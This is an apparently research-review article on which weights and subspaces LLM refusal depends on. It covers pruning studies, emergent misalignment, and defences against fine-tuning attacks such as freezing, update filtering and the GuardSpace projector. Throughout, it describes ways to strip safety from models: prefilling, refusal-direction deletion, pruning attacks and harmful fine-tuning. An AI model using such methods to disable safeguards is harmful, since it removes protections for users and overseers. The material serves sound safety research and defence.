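Pruning studies test more directly which weights a safety behaviour depends on. Researchers set a small group of weights to zero, then check whether the model loses the behaviour (the weights are necessary) and keeps its other abilities (the weights are selective). Some recent studies also retrain the pruned model to see whether the behaviour returns through other weights.

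### Scoring the weights

A language model has billions of weights, so nobody can remove them one at a time and test each result. Researchers instead estimate the importance of every weight at once, using a loss that is low when the model gives a particular response a high probability. Setting a weight W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −W·∇L, where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The importance score is the same product without the minus sign:

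I(W) = W · ∇L

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages this score over many harmful answers to find the weights that help a model write them. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its slope is −0.2. Its score is −0.1, so zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. If the slope were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and zeroing the weight should make the harmful answer more likely.

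The two weights have opposite effects, but their scores have the same absolute value. Wei and colleagues had used absolute values, which put both kinds of weight on one list. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign and pruned only weights with negative scores.

Many of the weights that help write a harmful answer also help write any answer. Both groups therefore scored the weights again on ordinary requests and took the set difference, pruning only the weights that ranked near the top for the target behaviour but not for ordinary tasks. If 1,000 weights rank near the top for harmful answers and 900 of them also do for ordinary ones, this method prunes only the other 100. For the ordinary tasks, Orgad and colleagues did use absolute values, to protect every influential weight, whatever the direction of its influence.

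The score only estimates how removing a weight would change the loss, using the slope at the weight's current value. If the loss is (1 − w)² and w is 1, the slope and the score are both zero, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1. The evidence therefore comes from pruning the selected weights and comparing the result with controls.

### Refusal in Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues introduced the set-difference design in 2024 to study refusal in Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. In the smaller model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the success rate of harmful requests to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before pruning. Removing the top-scoring safety weights without taking the set difference also stopped the model from refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35. Evidently, many of the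 weights that most influenced refusal were also necessary for language in general.

The overlap was smaller in MLP layers than in attention layers. Wei and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions using the activity of one attention head at a time. More than half the heads allowed over 95% accuracy. However, removing the most accurate ones separated safety from utility less well than the set difference did, so a component can carry information about harm even if refusal doesn't depend on it.

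The 3% figure does not measure the size of the refusal mechanism. Orgad and colleagues later disabled refusal in newer models using a different set of weights, about 2,600 times smaller than the set Wei and colleagues' method selected. They report that the two sets had similar effects on behaviour but barely overlapped (0.02% in Llama-3.1-8B).

How much we can infer about uniqueness from the 0.02% overlap depends on how it was calculated. If it is a share of the smaller set, the two sets are almost entirely different. If it is the number of shared weights divided by the number that appear in at least one set, the highest possible value was about 0.04%, so about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. Either way, the number of weights that "carry refusal" depends heavily on the method used to select them.

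### Weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues mainly studied the opposite of refusal, a model's ability to write a harmful answer once it no longer refuses. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, all trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An automated grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (a specific and fully compliant answer).

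The researchers had to test the models under attack, because it is hard to tell from a refusal what a model could otherwise write. One attack, prefilling, starts the model's reply with the opening words of a compliant answer. Another disables refusal inside the model. The most demanding test combined both attacks.

Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 70,000 to 140,000 weights in a model with 14 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers. On held-out requests from the dataset used to choose the weights, the best settings cut the score under the combined attack by 82% to 95%, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most five percentage points.

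The effect was weaker on a separate set of harmful requests. Under the same attack, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Some other attacks also remained partly effective. When the prompt contained 256 invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the pruned Llama model scored 0.24 and the original scored 0.43. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original.

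Pruned models that could still refuse usually did, even when the opening of their response was prefilled. Models with refusal disabled often produced repetitive or incoherent text when asked for something harmful. They still answered ordinary questions coherently, so the pruning had not broken their general ability to write.

Pruning these weights also did some damage to performance on ordinary tasks. Instruction following suffered most, partly because the pruned models refused too often. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but often apologized first. This damage barely showed on standard benchmarks. Orgad and colleagues found it only by testing a subject close to ones the models had learned to refuse.

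Pruning weights chosen for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one category, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, after removing any requests that belonged to both. Harmful answers fell substantially for almost every pair of categories. The selected weights also overlapped much more between two harmful categories than between a harmful category and trivia questions. If each kind of harm had a separate mechanism, removing the weights for one should have left the others working.

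Writing harmful content also proved partly separable from understanding it. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, although the quality of the explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Llama also wrongly labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2% before pruning. Orgad and colleagues could not remove Llama's ability to detect harm without damaging its general language ability.

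They describe the selected weights as necessary but not sufficient for harmful generation. Removing these weights impairs harmful generation, but a model that kept only them would produce nothing useful, because the full mechanism also includes the parts that handle grammar, facts and everything else an answer needs.

The pruning also did not erase the underlying knowledge. A small amount of further training on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to comply, although some of the new answers looked like harmful answers but lacked the practical content.

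### Comparison with other weights

To test whether removing any 0.001% of a model's weights would damage harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues also pruned random weights. From each matrix, they drew the same number of weights as in the targeted set, with nearly the same distribution of sizes. Pruning these had essentially no effect on harmful answers or ordinary tasks. This rules out the number and size of the targeted weights as an explanation for the damage, but it is a weak test, because most individual weights in a large model have little effect on anything.

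A harder comparison pruned the next-ranked group of weights and left the top group in place. This reduced harmful answers, but less than pruning the top group did. The difference was small under prefilling alone and larger under the combined attack, especially in the Qwen models. In Llama, pruning the second group also did more damage to instruction following.

The ranking is therefore informative, but the top group has no sharp boundary. Harmful generation depends on the second group too, and the weights counted as the location depend on where the researchers set the cutoff. The result also suggests that the second group contains more than idle backups, because removing those should have little effect while the main mechanism is intact.

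Orgad and colleagues then tested whether their method could isolate any ability it was applied to. This time they used trivia answers to score the weights and choose which to prune. In all three models, factual accuracy and harmful generation fell roughly in proportion, so the method did not separate factual knowledge from harmful generation.

Some of that joint decline is unsurprising, because a useful harmful answer needs facts, whereas a trivia answer does not need the ability to help with crime. A comparison with another narrow behaviour, such as writing poetry or giving legal advice, would be better evidence of whether harmful generation is unusual. Orgad and colleagues claim only that their method does not make every ability look separable, not that harmful generation is the only separable ability.

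### How separability grows during training

Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. If harmful generation is separable, researchers should be able to reduce it greatly with little loss of other abilities. For Llama-3.1-8B under prefilling, harmful generation fell by 92% in the aligned model but only 48% in the pretrained one, with a loss of at most five points in trivia accuracy.

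The OLMo-3 model with 7 billion weights allowed a more detailed comparison, because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The later stages are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers achieved with a loss of at most ten points in trivia accuracy.

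| OLMo-3 checkpoint | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| After training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| After DPO | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seemed to work well, but mostly because it made the model refuse more. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced harmful generation by only 39%. After DPO, pruning damaged the model's ability to write the harmful answer itself. Orgad and colleagues call this change mechanistic compression, meaning that alignment training makes harmful generation depend on a smaller set of weights that the model needs less for other things.

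Orgad and colleagues have suggestive evidence that alignment causes the compression. Mistral-7B, which its developers trained to follow instructions but not specifically to be safe, showed little separability once refusal was disabled. But later checkpoints have had more training of every kind, and no experiment added or removed only the safety data. Pretrained Qwen models were also almost as separable as the aligned versions. They attribute this to alignment-like examples in Qwen's pretraining data, since the pretrained models already refused some requests.

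Harmful generation was also easier to separate in larger Qwen2.5 models. It could not be separated in the model with 1.5 billion weights, could be separated with considerable loss at 7 billion, and was most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

Two models with the same architecture can differ in whether they contain a selective set of weights for a behaviour, depending on how developers trained them. Failing to find such a set in one model therefore does not rule out finding one in another.

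### Few layers or many

Orgad and colleagues next tested whether each behaviour depends on a narrow range of layers. They took the weights that disabled a behaviour when pruned throughout the model and pruned only those in a continuous run of layers. If pruning in half the layers reproduced the full effect, they kept dividing that half.

Refusal was localized to 5 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 48 in the smaller Qwen model and 7 of 64 in the larger one. This fits the idea that refusal acts as a gate, a single stage that controls whether the model uses its other abilities.

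Harmful generation could not be narrowed to a short run of layers in this way. In Llama, the shortest run of consecutive layers that reproduced the full effect covered half the model. In the Qwen models, no run of up to half the layers reproduced it. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, pruning only the first half of the layers left a harmfulness score of 0.70, pruning only the second half left 0.63, and pruning both lowered it to 0.13.

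The scores look more like redundancy between early and late layers, with each half able to make up for damage to the other. If harmful generation were a chain in which every selected weight was essential, damage to either half should have broken it. Orgad and colleagues say only that the supporting weights are spread widely, and they did not test for compensation directly.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, reached a different conclusion about layers using activations instead of weights. They studied six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Their method, causal mediation analysis, measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component. They paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones, such as instructions for making a bomb and for making a cake. They then copied a component's activations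 from the harmless run into the harmful run and measured whether the model's next-word probabilities moved towards those of the harmless run:

effect = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(harmful, after copying) − P(harmless)|

Each pair of bars denotes the total difference between two sets of probabilities, and this difference ranges from 0 to 2. If the difference falls from 1.2 to 0.9 after copying, the effect is 0.3.

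The effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the final layer. It was larger for MLP blocks than for attention. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises in late MLP blocks and that a sparse set of neurons in the final layer acts as a gate.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak in several places. The researchers describe the layer experiment as replacing the whole hidden state at every position. Everything after a layer depends only on its hidden state, so a complete replacement at any layer should reproduce the harmless run exactly. The near-zero effects in the middle layers suggest that the experiment replaced only part of the state. In the one example they examined in detail, copying a late layer changed the most likely next word-piece from "calor" to "shelter", neither of which begins a refusal or a useful answer.

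The data also do not support Ganguli and Moraffah's claim that the neurons involved are sparse. They base it on the finding that copying small blocks of neurons had no significant effect, even where copying a whole layer did. But if a few neurons controlled the output, copying the blocks that contained them should have had a significant effect. Many small contributions, or several neurons that can replace one another, would explain the result better.

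The two studies also measured different things. The difference between a harmful and a harmless request may have the most effect on the next word at a late layer, even though the weights that compute the answer are spread throughout the model. The models were also meant to refuse the harmful requests, so moving their predictions towards those of the harmless run may be better evidence about refusal than about writing harmful content.

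### Emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues applied the same scoring method to emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated subjects. This is one of the few pruning experiments on a safety property other than refusal or harmful answers.

They first trained a copy of each model on bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports or risky financial advice. They used the copy's answers to score the weights of the original model, then pruned the original and trained it on the same kind of bad advice. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training data.

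Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and for every subject. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on as strongly as unpruned models did, so pruning had not simply blocked learning. Pruning weights chosen using one subject often also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Pruning random weights did not help, and pruning the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally, which suggests that emergent misalignment and harmful answers depend on largely different weights.

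This experiment is a more demanding test than ordinary pruning because the models were trained on thousands of examples after the weights were removed. That training could have produced broad misalignment in another way, but it largely did not. However, the test covers only three similar datasets and one training method, and pruning sometimes harmed other abilities. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model became noticeably worse at programming when the researchers used the extreme-sports data to choose which weights to remove.

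### Rebuilding refusal without its main neurons

If many parameter settings can produce refusal, a model that loses its main refusal neurons should be able to learn to refuse using other neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) came close to testing this directly in *Addition by Subtraction*. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between matched harmful and harmless prompts, then pruned them in stages, starting with the most important. Between stages, they used DPO to train the rest of the model to refuse harmful requests. By the end of training, all the identified neurons were inactive.

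They then restored the neurons and attacked the retrained model. The attack searched again for safety neurons, so it could find new ones as well as the old ones, and pruned about 1% of the neurons in each of five rounds. The table shows the average of each request's highest harmfulness score across the rounds, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Original, 5 rounds | Retrained, 5 rounds | Retrained, 15 rounds |
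|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The retrained models gave far fewer harmful answers than the originals, even after losing three times as many neurons. They also withstood two other attacks better, one that chooses neurons by a different method and one that removes a refusal direction from the activations. The improvement therefore extended beyond the method Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used in training.

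Extra safety training could explain part of the improvement, since it might strengthen refusal without spreading it. In Gemma, retraining without any pruning lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and retraining while pruning random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Pruning the safety neurons in stages lowered it to 0.23, so more than half of the improvement depended on removing those particular neurons. Pruning them all at the start lowered the score only to 0.38.

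Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, found an even larger difference between ordinary safety training and training designed to spread refusal across many neurons. During their training, they kept the 8,000 highest-scoring refusal neurons inactive and randomly switched off 15% of the others at each step, so that refusal could not come to depend on another small group. After ordinary safety training, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model complied with none of 313 harmful requests before a pruning attack and 245 after it. After Xie and colleagues' training, the model complied with none before the attack and 9 after it.

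The two versions of the model therefore looked equally safe in an ordinary test, although one depended much more heavily on a few neurons. The contrast was smaller in a 3-billion-weight Llama model, where 22 attacks succeeded after ordinary safety training and 7 succeeded after the new method.

The experiments support the idea that refusal can form in other neurons. *Mask2Shield* (2026), a related project, compares this with recovery in children who lose the left half of the brain, citing evidence that areas on the right can then support language. But neither Dashtbani and Dmitrienko nor Xie and colleagues tested the final model with only the original safety neurons removed, which would be the simplest way to show that the other neurons can produce refusals on their own. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they inferred the wider spread of refusal from its resistance to attack and did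 not measure it.

Researchers also disagree about whether identifying the neurons once is enough. Gao, Quan and colleagues (*NeuronGuard*, 2026) argue that the list quickly becomes outdated as the weights change, so they identify the neurons again at regular intervals during training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that their original list was sufficient. Both approaches move refusal away from its first location, so a map of refusal neurons describes one trained model and may not hold after further training.

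### What pruning can miss

Redundancy can make the importance score miss a mechanism before pruning begins. Suppose a model refuses fully whenever two signals add up to at least 1, and each signal is already 1. A small change to either does not affect refusal, so both have a slope and score of zero. The method would select neither for pruning, even though removing both would end refusal. This is worse than the case of two identical copies, where the experimenter at least removes one copy and sees no change.

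Pruning thousands of weights together avoids part of the problem, because it can remove several copies at once if they all score highly. Positive and negative results are still not equally strong evidence. If pruning stops a behaviour, the model had no complete backup for it on the prompts tested, but if pruning has little effect, the weights may be irrelevant or other parts of the model may have compensated. This ambiguity applies to two negative results, the claim that factual knowledge is not separable and the failure to find a narrow range of layers for harmful generation.

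A model can also stop showing a behaviour while keeping the mechanism for it. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes such a case in R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Pruning neurons associated with reasoning restored safe responses to harmful requests. The reasoning training had apparently stopped the safety mechanism from activating without removing it, though in ordinary testing it would have seemed to be gone.

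The calibration data, meaning the examples used to score the weights, also partly determines which weights appear important. Orgad and colleagues found that scoring worked substantially better on plain text than on the same text in the chat format the models normally use. They suspect that the chat format led the scoring to pick out weights that process the formatting. Using 412 ordinary examples protected other abilities better than using 128, and pruning often damaged the model's general performance when they used fewer than 50 harmful examples.

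The studies also share much of their data. Wei and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues, and Ganguli and Moraffah all drew on AdvBench, a collection of short, openly harmful requests. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had used three independent datasets, and a refusal mechanism found with blunt requests may not be the one that handles ambiguous or disguised ones. Orgad and colleagues got weaker results on a second set of requests, which shows that the choice of requests affects the findings.

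The pruning studies cover only a few similar models, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, and the largest has 32 billion weights. The trend across four sizes of Qwen suggests that harmful generation may be even easier to isolate in larger models, but nobody has published a comparable pruning experiment on the most capable systems. The developers of those systems keep the weights private and use different safety training methods.

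## Fine-tuning studies: freezing weights and filtering updates

Pruning can show which weights refusal depends on in a finished model. Developers who release a model, or let customers fine-tune it, also need refusal to survive further training. If they know which weights matter, they can freeze them, or they can filter each update to remove the part that threatens safety. Both methods can limit accidental damage, but freezing has failed against modest amounts of harmful data, and how well filtering works depends heavily on what the filter removes.

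### Freezing the most important weights

Wei and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat by their importance for refusal, froze the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned the rest on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then complied with.

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
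|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

With 50 examples, freezing 48% of the weights made no difference. Freezing clearly helped only with 10 examples, and even then the model complied with about a third of harmful requests when 48% of its weights were frozen. The experiment used one model. It also did not test freezing randomly chosen weights, so the benefit at 10 examples may have come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

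### What the failure could mean

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the frozen mechanism. Alternatively, the ranking may have missed part of the mechanism, and training then damaged that unfrozen part.

A mechanism can stay intact and still lose its effect. Suppose a model refuses whenever r·s is greater than c, where s is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for all others, r is a weight equal to 2, and c is the model's general readiness to answer, equal to 1. Setting r to zero ends refusal and changes nothing else, so a pruning study would identify r as the location of refusal. But freezing r does not protect refusal, because training the model to answer questions can raise c to 3. For harmful requests, r·s is still 2, so the model no longer refuses them.

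An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by checking, after training, whether the frozen part still works and where the damage is.

Wei and colleagues credit the idea of alternative pathways to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied safety training rather than attacks on it. Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text. The trained model bypassed the capabilities behind toxic text rather than losing them, and a simple method returned it to its toxic behaviour. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models and argues that DPO does more than dampen a few toxic neurons, so the bypass may involve many small changes. Harmful training might likewise bypass refusal without removing it, but that needs its own evidence.

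In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, each on 100 harmful examples. They then scored every weight by multiplying how far training had moved it by the slope of the loss. Copying the top-scoring 20% of weights from the fine-tuned model into the original made the original about as unsafe as the fine-tuned model. When they froze those weights and repeated the fine-tuning, they found a new set with a comparable effect.

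Poppi and colleagues take this as confirmation of the alternative-pathway hypothesis. However, their score locates the changes that ended refusal, and these need not be in the weights that originally produced refusal. The result shows that several different sets of changes can end refusal, but not whether the original mechanism still works.

### Freezing whole layers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested both points in six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They first fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Then, at one layer, they replaced the damaged model's entire hidden state with the original's at every step of generation. Replacing the state at an early layer had little effect, but replacing it beyond a certain depth abruptly restored refusal. The layers above that depth could evidently still produce a refusal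 when they received the original model's hidden state, which suggested protecting the layers below.

The researchers froze every layer up to that depth (18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Llama, which had originally refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests, then refused at most 1%. The other five models refused at most 4%.

The depth at which refusal returned had also moved. In one series of runs on Llama, refusal returned at layer 15 when the attacker could train every layer, and at layer 27 or 28 when layers 0 to 17 were frozen. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the depth at layer 15. Freezing layers 0 to 17 therefore shifted the damage from the lower layers to higher ones.

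The frozen layers computed exactly what they had before the attack, so damage to them cannot explain the loss of refusal. The attack may have built a new pathway, but it could also have succeeded by breaking any of the later steps that turn the frozen layers' signal into a refusal. The researchers could eliminate refusal by deleting its activation direction at the final layer alone.

Counting refusal phrases somewhat overstates the failure. A separate classifier, Llama-Guard, rated all six models less harmful when the layers were frozen. In OLMo-2-13B, 23% to 63% of answers were unsafe with freezing, compared with 89% to 95% without. Across the six frozen models, 30% of answers contained no standard refusal phrase but were rated safe, up from 7%. Two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no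 such effect, so the choice of layers mattered.

Freezing also worked against very small amounts of harmful data. Llama withstood 10 harmful examples but not 25. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the model kept refusing 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned its intended task. When 15 of 100 were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing can therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker can include more.

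In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that freezing a band of middle layers largely preserved refusal when models were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and data containing a hidden trigger. This result turned out to depend on the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues froze the same bands in the same four models but trained the models on harmful examples. The models then refused at most 19% of harmful requests, and freezing these bands worked no better than freezing an equal number of other layers.

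### Searching for a safety subspace

A developer can filter the update that training produces instead of freezing parts of the model. This works best if safety has directions in parameter space that ordinary learning does not need. Ponkshe and colleagues tested that assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

Their candidate subspaces come from the difference between the base and aligned models' weights. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition splits that difference into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much each contributes to its size. With the top k directions as the columns of a matrix U, the two parts of a later update ΔW are:

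parallel part = UUᵀ·ΔW

orthogonal part = ΔW − UUᵀ·ΔW

For example, suppose alignment changed a two-by-two matrix by 3 in the top left corner, 1 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The first direction accounts for 9/10 of the squared size of that change. With k = 1, the candidate safety subspace is the top row. If a later update has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the top row is the parallel part and the bottom row is the orthogonal part. The parallel part accounts for 5/30, or about 17%, of the update's squared size.

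Alignment training also teaches helpfulness, so Ponkshe and colleagues built a second set of subspaces from models they had trained only on safe answers. As controls, they used directions chosen at random from the same list and directions taken from a random matrix.

They first fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the parallel part of each update. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B when they kept a quarter of the directions:

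| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Random quarter of directions | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| Top quarter of directions | 0.53 | 1.80 |
| All | 0.61 | 2.09 |

The top directions retained 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, while random directions retained about 20% of each. The top directions accounted for no more of either update's squared size than the random ones did, so movement along them had more effect, whatever the model was learning.

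The symmetry was weaker in Llama-2-7B. The top quarter of directions retained 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with about 10% for a random quarter. For mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. The top directions may therefore have had some special importance for harmful learning in this model. But the comparison is rough, because mathematics accuracy rose by only 0.10 in total and the published figures are rounded to two decimals.

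Ponkshe and colleagues then tested the filter in its intended use. They trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, which raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 0.47 to 0.60 and its harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16. They then deleted the parallel part of the update, and accuracy and harmfulness fell together as they deleted more directions. Deleting the top directions lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so the filter was worse than a random one. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed steady in the two models they checked, which means the filter had not simply damaged the models' general abilities.

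They also compared the main directions of different updates directly. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the main directions of two updates, with k₁ and k₂ columns, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the double bars mean squaring every entry and adding the results. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5. Two random 40-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.01.

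Ponkshe and colleagues expected that if the alignment update and the harmful update shared a safety subspace, they would overlap more than any other pair, because alignment adds safety and harmful training removes it. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but these two never overlapped the most. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between the mathematics update and the harmful one. The researchers found the same pattern in a model trained for safety with DPO.

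The overlap result is weaker evidence than the filtering experiment. If harmful training bypasses refusal instead of reversing it, its update need not share directions with alignment, even if alignment has its own subspace. The useful and harmful updates also start from the same aligned model, which may make them more alike.

Activations from two sets of harmful prompts also did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can turn refusal on or off in a given model with a single activation direction. They dispute the stronger assumption behind many defences that safety has its own stable subspace, which developers can edit or preserve without affecting anything else.

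### Side effects between kinds of refusal

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can change one kind of refusal without affecting others. They used five categories of request, including copyright violations, sexual content and deception. For each category, they found the two directions along which activations varied most between instructions to comply and instructions to refuse. They then deleted those directions and measured the change in the model's preference for the word "REFUSE" over "COMPLY".

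Deleting one category's directions changed the other categories almost as much as the target category. In Llama-3-8B, the average change on a logarithmic scale was 4.06 for the target category and 3.71 for the others. Deleting random directions had effects 147 to 319 times smaller across three models. The side effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the directions for deception strongly affected sexual content, but deleting the directions for sexual content had little effect on deception.

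Much of this spillover is unsurprising, because the deleted directions included the general decision to refuse, which all five categories share. After Sharma and colleagues removed that shared part, the remaining overlap varied widely between categories and did not reliably predict the side effects. Large side effects occurred mainly when two categories overlapped and the deleted directions were also close to the decision to refuse. The experiment is good evidence that the kinds of refusal are not independent, but it did not test whether refusal as a whole can be separated from ordinary abilities.

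### Defences that report success

Several defences do use subspaces successfully, and the most informative is GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, built from two parts. They run harmful prompts through the aligned model and record the inputs X that reach each layer. One part of the method uses these inputs to find the weight directions most involved in handling harmful prompts, and freezes them. The other is a projector P, chosen so that PX = 0. Because every change to the weights passes through P,

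(W + ΔW·P)X = WX

and the layer's response to the recorded prompts stays the same whatever the model learns. If harmful prompts used only the first two of a layer's three inputs, for instance, training could change only the weights on the third.

The researchers tested each part separately by training Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics with 10% harmful examples:

| Version | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
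|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-rank training | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Frozen safety directions only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Freezing the located safety directions gave almost no protection, as in the earlier freezing experiments. Nearly all the protection came from the projector. With freezing and the projector together and 20% harmful data, the rate of harmful answers was 2.4%, compared with 60% for ordinary training.

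The projector can succeed where Ponkshe and colleagues' filter failed because it multiplies an update from the right, which limits the inputs the update can respond to, while their filter multiplies from the left, which limits the outputs it can produce. The projector requires only that harmful prompts use a limited and recognizable set of input directions, so safety doesn't need to have its own mechanism. The guarantee is exact only for the recorded prompts. In practice, the rate of harmful answers fell from 24.8% with 120 prompts to about 4% to 5% with 220 or more. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues mixed in ordinary harmful examples, not examples designed to defeat the projector.

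*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) changes the coordinates of the weights before choosing which to freeze. It rotates each weight matrix W into WU, where the columns of U are the main directions of the layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The layer still computes the same function, but each new coordinate combines many of the old weights. After a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on another task, 54% of attacks succeeded with nothing frozen, 34% with 10% of the original weights frozen, and 18% with half of them frozen. Freezing 10% of the new coordinates lowered the rate to 15%.

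A second comparison, on Llama-2-7B-chat, found a smaller benefit from the rotation. Attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 6.9% with them frozen in the rotated coordinates, where accuracy was also 1.4 percentage points lower. Freezing 1% of the rotated coordinates worked as well as freezing 10%. Refusal may be very concentrated in these coordinates, or training in them may itself be safer, since common training methods adjust the step size for each coordinate separately. A run in the rotated coordinates with nothing frozen would help distinguish these explanations, but the main ablation does not include one.

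Freezing ordinary weights helped much more in Kim and colleagues' experiments than in Wei and colleagues'. The training data may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues mostly trained models on narrow tasks such as mathematics, while Wei and colleagues used Alpaca, which trains a model to follow many kinds of instructions and so probably interferes with refusal more directly.

Correcting a few directions can also be enough to repair a damaged model. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a correction using 20 directions returned safety to its level before harmful fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues deleted the two strongest directions of the harmful update. In four models that had been fine-tuned briefly and only in their attention layers, this restored refusal to between 76% and 100%. But when Llama-3.1-8B was trained for eight epochs instead of three, the repair brought refusal back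 to only 35% of its original rate. The repair failed completely when the attacker deliberately spread the update over more directions. The harmful change was therefore concentrated in a few directions only under some training conditions, and repairing a model with a few directions does not imply that later damage must lie in the same ones.

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to redundancy among the parameters. They trained a model on harmful data while keeping it close to its original weights. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% while its distance from the original stayed nearly constant (0.90, then 0.88). They then let each update respond to only one randomly chosen input direction, and training restored harmful answers in every trial. This restriction still leaves thousands of adjustable numbers per matrix, because the update can change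 the output in any direction. Even so, the result fits the evidence that many different functions lie near a trained model, and it suggests that listing every dangerous direction is impossible.

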